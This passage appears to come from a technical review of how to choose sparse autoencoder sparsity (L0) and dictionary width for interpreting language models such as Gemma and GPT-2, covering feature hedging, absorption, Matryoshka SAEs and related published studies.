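| Four selected layers | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |

A user therefore has twelve combinations of width and L0 to choose from for the residual stream at each of the four selected layers. The team also trained one combination at those layers with extra seeds, so users can check whether a latent depends on the seed.

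McDougall and colleagues changed the JumpReLU penalty so that they could aim directly for a particular L0, called T:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (2 / T) × (L0 − T)²

The penalty is zero when L0 equals T and grows as L0 moves away from T in either direction. If T is 50, an SAE with 40 active latents gets the same penalty as one with 60. This makes it much easier to fill in a planned grid of SAEs, but researchers still have to choose T.

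In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the notes that accompany the SAEs for one of the Gemma 3 models, Google generally recommends a width of 64k or 256k and a "medium" L0, between 30 and 60. It recommends medium because that works for most tasks, though it says this could vary and suggests browsing Neuronpedia to see what kinds of latents each setting gives. This advice is based on how useful the latents are rather than on loss, but it's informal.

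The advice is also hard to follow for some research. According to the technical paper, the SAEs that cover every layer have a target L0 of either 10 or 100, neither of which is medium, so someone who wants to trace a computation through the whole model has to use dictionaries that are sparser or denser than Google recommends.

### How people choose now

When researchers compare a new kind of SAE with a published one, they often pick the published SAE with the most similar L0. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, did this for a design that first transforms the activations and then uses the same directions to detect latents and to rebuild the activations. They trained it on Gemma 2 2B with several values of k. Gemma Scope has five dictionaries with 16,000 latents at each of the layers they studied, and the closest matches were these:

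| k in the new SAE | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest Gemma Scope L0, layer 12 | 41 | 82 | 176 | 445 |
| Closest Gemma Scope L0, layer 20 | 38 | 71 | 139 | 294 |

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues used the matches at 40 and 80 for their main results, and these are fairly close. At 320, the Gemma Scope dictionary has 39% more active latents at layer 12 and 8% fewer at layer 20. They call the matching approximate and point out that the SAEs also differed in what data they were trained on and how much.

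They controlled for the amount of training more carefully when they compared their design with the TopK SAEs from SAEBench. Their own SAEs were trained on about 29 million tokens, so they compared them with a SAEBench checkpoint from about 30 million tokens as well as the final one, from 300 million. Without the earlier checkpoint, it would have been hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the design or the amount of training.

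Matching on width limited which SAEs they could include in their main results. Those results are for dictionaries with 16,000 latents, and the new design did slightly better than the other SAEs of that size on a set of 113 classification tasks. A Matryoshka SAE was also available for Gemma 2 2B, but only with 32,000 latents, so it appears only in an appendix. In that comparison, at k = 40, it did about as well as the new design at layer 12 and better at layer 20, so the main results alone give a different picture of which design is best for those tasks.

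Barez and colleagues collected the following rules of thumb for people training their own SAEs on different parts of a model. The Gated SAEs in the table use one calculation to determine whether a latent fires and another to determine how strongly.

| Where the activations come from | Types of SAE | Latents per activation dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, early layers | Gated, TopK | 2–4 |
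| Residual stream, middle layers | Gated, JumpReLU | 4–8 |
| Residual stream, late layers | TopK, Gated | 8–16 |
| Attention outputs | Gated, L1 | Possibly fewer |

For MLPs, Barez and colleagues suggest a transcoder, which uses sparse latents to predict an MLP's output from its input. The right choice also depends on the purpose. SAEs are best suited to exploring what features a model might have. If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a classifier trained on labelled examples is more direct. For an SAE that monitors a model while people use it, a small dictionary takes less compute. If there isn't much time for tuning, they suggest TopK, and researchers commonly report values of k between 32 and 150.

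They describe these as heuristics and warn that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful. They recommend trying several types of SAE and trusting findings more when they hold across types.

The rules about width also don't match what the companies did. Gao and colleagues trained many of their GPT-2 small SAEs on layer 8 of 12. Even if that counts as a late layer, the rule would give about 6,000 to 12,000 latents, but they used 32,768 in several experiments and 131,072 in others. Their measurements of individual latents generally improved as the dictionaries got wider.

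## How many latents should fire on each token

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that each SAE has a correct L0, and that a wrong one changes the directions in the dictionary as well as the number of latents that fire. Most people instead treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between readability and reconstruction, and consider any fairly small value acceptable. Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3 have target L0s between 10 and 150, and researchers who train TopK SAEs commonly report k between 32 and 150.

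### How a low L0 produces mixed latents

An example with two features shows the mechanism. Suppose their directions, f₁ and f₂, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The features appear together on 30% of inputs, feature 2 appears alone on 10%, and feature 1 appears alone on some of the rest. The SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each input.

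One dictionary holds the true directions, f₁ and f₂. Another holds f₁ and a blend of the two, (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Their squared errors are:

| Features present | Probability | True dictionary | Dictionary with the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | any | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.30 | 0.05 |

When both features are present, the true dictionary can reproduce only one of them, while the blend reproduces both exactly. The blend does badly only when feature 2 appears alone, because the closest it can get to f₂ is half of f₁ plus half of f₂, which is off by ½ along both f₁ and f₂. Since that happens on only 10% of inputs, the wrong dictionary has one-sixth of the true one's error.

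Gradient descent would lead to something like the blend even from a perfect start. If the second latent begins at f₂ and turns towards f₁ by an angle θ, the average error is

error = 0.3 × (1 − sin 2θ) + 0.1 × sin²θ

A turn of 10 degrees cuts the error from 0.30 to 0.20, and the error is lowest, about 0.046, at 40 degrees. The best turn depends on how often the features appear together. If they appeared together on 1% of inputs and feature 2 appeared alone on 40%, the best turn would be 1.4 degrees.

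Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a similar result for any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE can activate, a small rotation away from the correct dictionary lowers the error.

This is a form of feature hedging, a term from earlier work on SAE width. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than features merges parts of correlated features, and that narrower SAEs do it more. The reconstruction loss is the cause in both cases, because an SAE that can't represent every feature separately gets a lower error by putting some of the missing features into the latents it does use.

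Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this using synthetic data with five features, an average of two present at a time. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. When they started another SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up part of feature 0. When they made the correlations negative, the same latents picked up a negative amount of feature 0. Without correlations, the latents did not mix features. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

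The negative case could matter a good deal for language, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect, but didn't test, that such mixtures help explain why steering (adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour) often works less well than hoped.

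The proof explains only part of the pattern. It implies that latents take on a positive amount of a missing feature whether or not the features are correlated, but in the experiment the correlation determined both whether they mixed and with which sign. This may be because the SAE in the proof has no offsets. In a trained SAE, the decoder offset can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. Each latent then only has to correct for that feature being more or less common than usual when the latent fires, which depends on the correlation.

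TopK sets the same limit on every token. If eleven features are present on average, many tokens contain more than eleven, so the proof still applies to TopK at k = 11. BatchTopK can give those tokens extra latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK because the designs are so similar, but the right k for TopK may be higher than the average number of features.

### The case against plots of sparsity and reconstruction

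Papers that introduce a new kind of SAE usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the design with the lower curve as better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this practice on a larger synthetic model, with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature was present in about 35% of samples and the rarest in 5%. The features were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were present in each sample, so the true L0 was 11.

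An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst. An SAE built by hand from the true directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE generally had the lower error at L0s below 11, so anyone choosing between the two by error in that range would reject the correct dictionary.

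The comparison puts the correct dictionary at a disadvantage because it has to leave out more than half of the features present. At an L0 of 11 that disadvantage disappears, and training finds the correct dictionary anyway. The plot is therefore misleading below the true L0, which nobody knows for a real language model. Many comparisons may use L0s below the true one. For example, Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with five values of k, three of which (40, 80 and 160) are below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for layer 12.

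An earlier post about the same problem, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, distinguishes the dictionary an SAE learns from the number of latents it uses. Its synthetic data had 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. An SAE trained with k = 5 learned the right directions, and its error was 0.53 when only its four strongest latents were allowed to fire. An SAE trained with k = 4 had a lower error, 0.42, but learned the wrong directions. Reducing the number of active latents after training reduces accuracy but leaves the dictionary unchanged, so someone who wants a short list of latents to read could train at a higher L0 and look at only the strongest few.

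### When too many latents fire

When L0 is higher than necessary, several dictionaries can reconstruct the data almost perfectly, so minimizing the loss does little to favor the true one. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still learned many latents correctly. In the 20-feature model, the latents were slightly wrong at k = 6 and mostly wrong at k = 8. A high L0 harmed rare features more than common ones, while a low L0 did the opposite.

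An SAE can fail to recover most features if its L0 is too high. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a small network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. With about four active latents, TopK SAEs recovered all 22 in every run, meaning that some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with each feature. With about 13, they recovered only 11%, even though their reconstruction error was around a tenth of that of L1 SAEs with similar sparsity. Thirteen active latents in eight dimensions is an extreme case, because that many directions can reproduce almost any vector. An L0 of 200 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is far less extreme.

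An L0 that is too low is harder to correct during training than one that is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data while gradually moving L0 to the correct value of 11. The SAE that started at 20 ended with the right features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones, probably because the mixed latents had settled into a local minimum. A practitioner who wants to adjust L0 during training should therefore start high and lower it.

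*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* also tries to avoid choosing a single L0 by adding two reconstruction losses, one computed with a low L0 and one with a high L0. With the right balance between them, the combined loss recovered all 20 features. But the researchers found that balance by comparing the latents with the known features. On a real network, where the features aren't known, the balance would be another unknown setting.

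### A criterion that doesn't need the true features

If a low L0 puts parts of the same common features into many latents, those latents should start to resemble each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average over all pairs of latents i and j:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. Suppose the true features are perpendicular, and each latent contains its own feature plus 0.3 of one shared feature. Each pair of latents then has a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with zero for the correct dictionary. The researchers train SAEs of the same width with many values of L0 and look for the lowest score.

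The 2025 version of the paper used a related criterion, the nth decoder projection score. It projects a batch of B activation vectors onto every decoder column, sorts all the results from largest to smallest, and takes the one at rank n × B:

sₙ = the (n × B)th largest value of (x − c) · dᵢ

Here c is the decoder offset. The user sets n well above any plausible L0, so the score describes latents whose features are absent. In a clean dictionary, the activation has almost no component along those latents, and the score is close to zero. If the latents contain pieces of other features, many of them align with the activation by chance, and the score rises. The pairwise version avoids the need to choose n.

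On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the true L0 when the researchers compressed the same features into 40 dimensions to make them overlap. c_dec also worked for JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, much like the flat stretches that Conjecture had looked for in 2022.

### Gemma and Llama

The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. To check the criterion, they also measured sparse probing accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks.

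| Model and layer | SAE type | Where c_dec is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7 | BatchTopK | At a clear minimum |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Somewhere in a long, shallow region |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Around 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Around 250–300 |

All the curves rise steeply at low L0. For the Llama layer and layer 5 of Gemma, the bend just before that rise is at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing also peaks. The bend also seems to match the probing peak at layer 12, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 at 200–250. Most of the SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents.

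The evidence that a very low L0 is harmful is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the minimum of the curve in the synthetic experiments, but they rely on the bend for the language models because the minimum can lie elsewhere. Locating the bend leaves room for judgement, especially for someone who can also see the probing results. They acknowledge that the minima are broad and say the score is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one.

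A shallow minimum isn't surprising in a space this large. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent also contained 0.1 of one shared feature, c_dec would rise by only about a tenth, to between 0.018 and 0.019. Other differences between dictionaries could easily hide the effect of moderate mixing.

The score can also rank a worse dictionary above a better one. It would not detect latents that blend features in separate pairs, because (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₃ + f₄)/√2 are still perpendicular. It might also penalize a correct dictionary if the language model represents related features, such as "cat" and "dog", with similar directions. The synthetic data doesn't test this case, because its features are perpendicular or nearly random. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also leave out features that aren't single directions.

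There may not be one correct L0, even for a particular dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma onto the decoder columns of several BatchTopK SAEs and plotted the values. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the values were widely spread around zero, as expected from mixed latents. They were much closer to zero at 200 and closer still at 750, but the plot for 750 also had a large hump of high values. The researchers suspect that at 750 some latents fired too often and others not often enough.

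A BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all its latents after training, so it can't correct both errors. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, kept much higher probing accuracy at high L0. The harm from setting L0 too high therefore depends on the type of SAE.

### Other evidence on probing and interpretability

Sparse probing is the main outside check on the bend. Probing could improve with L0 because the latents become cleaner, or because they fire on more of the examples they should. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 gave higher recall, which is the share of a feature's appearances that its latent catches, and lower precision, which is the share of a latent's firings that are correct. This trade-off could produce a peak in probing accuracy even if the latents' directions hardly changed. The peak is also fairly small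 at layer 12, where the plotted F1 scores range from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, and probing scores are noisy.

Results on that benchmark, where the true L0 is about 34, don't clearly show which L0 is best. Chanin compared five types of SAE at seven L0s between 15 and 45, using both recovery scores.

| What the score measures | Type of SAE | Best L0 between 15 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at the right times (F1) | L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, matching pursuit | 15, the lowest tested |
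| Firing at the right times (F1) | Matryoshka | About 25–30 |
| Matching the true directions | All five | No clear optimum; level or slightly better at higher L0 |

The slight improvement in directions fits the argument of *Sparse but Wrong*, but the change is far smaller than in the 50-feature model, where an L0 of 5 spoiled every latent. For most designs, F1 scores are highest at the lowest L0. Someone who wants directions for steering might therefore choose a higher L0 than someone who wants to detect when a feature is present, even if both can check against the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for their follow-up experiments because they considered it a good setting for most of the SAEs.

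The benchmark supports the claim that SAEs exploit correlations between features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened these correlations, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly. Even at the best L0, the highest F1 score was about 0.88, whereas simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97.

Tests of interpretability partly favour sparser dictionaries. In OpenAI's experiments on GPT-2 small, for example, explainability generally fell as k grew. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give a separate reason to keep L0 low. Human readers couldn't use an explanation of one token that listed a thousand latents, even if the dictionary matched every concept to exactly one latent. They treat this requirement as distinct from whether the latents are correct.

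Zhang and Wang also found a drawback to lower L0. They measured each latent's dominance, meaning its share of the total activation on an input. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, lower L0 went with higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. Across all the SAEs they tested, the dominant latents were less interpretable and more redundant than others. They ask whether extra sparsity really separates features more finely or mostly turns off weaker latents and concentrates the activation in a few strong ones. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, since the average share is 5% with 20 active latents and 0.5% with 200. That doesn't explain why the dominant latents were harder to interpret, which is closer to what we would expect from hedging.

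Because the evidence is mixed, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec alongside probing or other tests where those exist. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled concepts to probe for. It takes a lot of compute because it requires training a range of SAEs. They also tried an automatic search that adjusts L0 during a single run. It worked very well on synthetic data, but on language models it needed so much tuning that it was of limited use.

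An L0 chosen this way applies only to SAEs of the same width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with 25 latents on the 50-feature data. They expected it to represent the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 were present on average, and c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. The Gemma value of 200 comes from SAEs with 32,768 latents, so an L0 of 100 may be less of a mistake in an SAE half as wide. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the 25 latents contained pieces of the rarer features that had no latent of their own, and changing L0 could not remove those pieces.

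## How many latents a dictionary should have

A wider dictionary has room for some of these missing features, and some researchers hoped that a large enough one would contain all of a network's true features. In that case, the choice of width would mostly depend on how much compute was available.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary's latents form a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

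### Moving latents between dictionaries

The extra latents in a wider dictionary might describe something new or just describe the same things in finer detail. Leask and colleagues distinguished the two cases by stitching, which means adding a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measuring the reconstruction error again. This is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one contribution per latent. The error falls if the added latent carries information that the small SAE missed, and rises if the small SAE already had that information, because the sum then counts it twice.

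Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by cosine similarity. GPT-2 latents tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The researchers called these novel latents and the others reconstruction latents. A cutoff of 0.4 worked for the Gemma dictionaries, so the split between the two kinds is approximate.

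When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger dictionary were novel. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 when it wasn't, a gap twice as large as the larger SAE's. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a match with similarity above 0.7 when the two dictionaries were the same size.

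Reconstruction latents have to replace the similar latents in the small SAE instead of being added alongside them. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Sometimes one latent in the small SAE corresponded to two narrower ones in the large SAE. But some latents in the large SAE resembled several in the small one, as if those had merged.

The pressure for sparsity could explain both this and Anthropic's latents for "the" in physics. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a latent for each combination, so it uses just one. The nine latents contain no extra information, and the dictionary no longer has separate latents for the network's actual units, such as "blue" and "square". Widening a dictionary can therefore add missing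 features, but it can also replace correct latents with combinations.

### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE, to find out how many latents were combinations. They rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four "meta-latents", drawn from a new dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

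A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of size 3,072. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent with its nearest ordinary latent, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. Latents in the large dictionary are therefore, to a considerable extent, combinations of latents that a small dictionary learns.

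This is good evidence that widening a dictionary doesn't lead towards a list of basic units, but weaker evidence about what the basic units are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein that GPT-2 represents. Someone also had to choose the meta-SAE's width and sparsity, so we have no more reason to call its parts canonical than the latents.

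Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of width is subjective, and advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify that width, and that they didn't study dictionaries as large as Anthropic's. When they tried to predict labels from a single latent, the effect of width differed across the eight datasets they used. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in width.

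This advice works best when a task comes with a score. A researcher exploring a network to see what it represents has no score, and can only check whether the conclusion changes with the number of latents. The conclusion doesn't always change. For example, one analysis gave the same result with 16,000 latents as with 262,000.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the division of one latent into several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied it using the first letter of a token, a concept that is easy to check. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the paper found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This split does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the concept.

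They also found a worse problem, which they named feature absorption. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the reconstruction gets a similar amount of "starts with S" from either latent.

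Chanin and colleagues checked that this affected the language model's output. On the token "short", switching off latent 1085 affected the model's choice of first letter far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off had little effect once they had removed its "starts with S" component. So the model represents the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seems to stand for this fact does not activate.

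Their proof that sparsity rewards absorption uses two perpendicular features of strength 1. Let f₁ be "starts with S" and f₂ be "short", which never appears without f₁. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much absorption has happened:

latent 1 = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · x), with decoder direction f₁

latent 2 = ReLU(f₂ · x), with decoder direction f₂ + δf₁

On the token "short", x = f₁ + f₂. Latent 1 then has an activation of 1 − δ, latent 2 has an activation of 1, and the reconstruction is

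(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ. But the two activations add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as absorption increases. At δ = 1, latent 1 doesn't fire on "short" at all.

The proof lets the second decoder direction get longer as δ rises, but practitioners normally fix its length at one. With that restriction, latent 2 has to fire at √2 under full absorption. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but the sum falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1.

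TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but keeping one latent inactive lets another be active in its place. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and hundreds of published SAEs. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Width probably matters because a narrow dictionary is less likely to have a separate latent for "short".

A weaker form of absorption can happen even when the narrow feature sometimes appears without the general one. In a synthetic experiment where the narrow feature appeared alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength.

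A silent or missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't represent a concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A researcher with only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

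It is also risky to infer from a "blue square" latent that the network has a separate unit for blue squares, because the latent might exist only to let the SAE use one latent instead of two. Checking either inference requires evidence from outside the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the activations to find the "starts with S" direction, then tested whether it affected the model's answers. This method requires knowing in advance which concept to look for.

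Latents also miss examples of features unrelated to spelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model passages on which a latent fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. In Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents, an average of 92% to 94% of the new passages did so, compared with 85% to 87% in dictionaries with a million latents. Poor-quality passages don't explain the misses, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

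The latents that missed examples often scored well on interpretability, the usual standard. In one dictionary with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores fired on no more than half of the new passages. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or depended on a long context, which removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The drop between the two widths therefore applies only to latents that fire more often and depend on shorter contexts.

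### Choosing the width by description length

If sparsity alone favours ever wider dictionaries, one remedy is to charge for width. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, do this by imagining that someone has to send the activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to say which latent it is and how strongly it fires. If D is the width and B is the number of bits used for each strength, the message for one token needs at most about

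description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A wider dictionary makes each latent more expensive to name, but may need fewer latents. With B = 7, the formula gives these lengths for GPT-2:

| What the sender uses | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| An SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 |
| The 768 raw activations | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

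Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last case, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding. The SAE still has the shortest description, but its margin over the lookup table is much smaller than they report. The SAE also has an advantage because it is allowed some error. It explains 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

A researcher first decides how much error is acceptable, then trains SAEs with different widths and sparsities that meet this limit. For each SAE, the researcher rounds the activations as coarsely as the limit allows, calculates the average number of bits needed for each latent, and adds them up. The researcher then chooses the dictionary with the smallest total. Holding the error fixed prevents an SAE from scoring better by using hundreds of active latents to reconstruct more accurately, as some did when Bricken and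 colleagues tried a similar measure.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. The method selected an intermediate width, at which the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Latents in wider, sparser dictionaries looked like whole digits, and those in narrower ones looked like small fragments. The result is appealing, but people can see that digits are made of strokes, whereas nobody has a comparable picture of what the parts of a language model's activations should look like.

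The method can also discourage some unnecessary splitting. Suppose features A and B each appear on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0. But if A and B are independent, specifying which latents are active takes 0.95 bits per token with three latents and 0.94 with two. If A and B appear together on 8% of tokens, the three-latent version takes 0.69 bits, so the method favours splitting.

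Minimizing description length doesn't prevent absorption unless the researcher also changes the code. Suppose "animal" applies to 25% of tokens and "bird" to 5%, and every bird is an animal. Separate codes for "animal" and "bird" need 1.10 bits per token. Replacing "animal" with "animal other than a bird" lowers this to 1.01 bits, so minimizing description length favors the same gap in the general latent as sparsity does. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code that specifies whether "bird" applies only when "animal" does. This needs 0.99 bits, but it requires knowing or learning which latents belong under which.

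The method therefore assumes that people can understand latents separately, that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret, and that someone can set a sensible limit on the error. A different limit could select a different width. Even if these assumptions hold, the shortest description of the activations might not use the same units as the network.

### Estimating the width from effects on the output

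Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, look for a limit in the language model itself. They ask how many independent directions in a layer affect the model's output. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in each activation would change each output score. They average JᵀJ over many texts, find its eigenvalues, and divide these by their total to get shares λᵢ. The layer's causal dimensionality is

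κ = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If ten perpendicular directions affected the output equally and no others had any effect, κ would be 10. κ can't exceed the number of activations, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B.

Calculating κ directly would take too much compute, so they estimated it from Gemma Scope dictionaries of seven widths with similar L0. They gave each latent an approximate score for its effect on the output and set a threshold that 2% of the latents in the narrowest dictionary passed. They applied the same threshold to the other dictionaries.

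| Width | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 262,144 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents above the threshold | 328 | 240 | 171 | 532 | 488 | 763 | 1,427 |

The number above the threshold grew about fourfold from the narrowest dictionary to the widest, while the number that fired reasonably often grew almost sixteenfold. Sarkar and Deka fitted a saturating curve to the last four counts, which gave a limit of about 1,990. By that curve, a dictionary would need about 2.6 million latents to reach 95% of the limit.

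The evidence for a limit is weak. The last doubling of width nearly doubled the count, so the levelling off comes from the shape of the chosen curve. Two 95% intervals for κ, 0 to 4,225 and 545 to 5,130, both extend past the maximum of 2,304. Sarkar and Deka treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A check of whether the slow growth held at other thresholds also failed the standard they had set in advance.

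The estimate assumes that a wide enough dictionary has latents covering every direction that matters, that the approximate scores rank latents correctly, and that no latents are dead. The scores agreed well with exact measurements for the most influential latents. But the method counts latents, not directions, and several latents can share one direction. In a set of dictionaries whose L0 was not held steady, the count reached 28,801, far more than the number of directions available. On synthetic data with 50 directions that affected the output, the latents above the threshold matched none of them in any of 24 tests. Even an accurate κ would therefore be a poor guide to how many latents a good dictionary needs.

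### Training several sizes together

Bussmann and colleagues tried to avoid choosing between general and specific latents. A Matryoshka SAE, which they named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. Each consists of the first m latents and has to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Apart from a small term for reviving dead latents, the loss is

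loss = Σ over chosen sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. For Gemma 2 2B, they used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes much later. If the general latent stopped firing on "short", the smaller dictionaries would have no other latent for the initial S, and their reconstruction errors would rise. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. It also needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

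The choice of total width matters less with this design. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, whereas other designs often got worse. But someone still has to choose the nested sizes, and these involve a similar compromise:

| Change from five equally weighted sizes | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
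| Three sizes | Loss recovered | Absorption, removal of spurious correlations |
| Ten sizes | Absorption, slightly | Loss recovered, automated interpretability |
| More weight on the larger sizes | Language model's loss | Absorption, removal of spurious correlations |

Bussmann and colleagues consider five groups of latents a reasonable balance and say the exact number isn't critical. They also tried drawing the group sizes at random during training, which did about as well or slightly worse. They still had to choose how to draw them. The boundaries between groups matter because the loss protects a general latent only from latents in later groups. If "starts with S" and "short" are in the same group, every dictionary that contains one also contains the other, so absorption still saves a latent.

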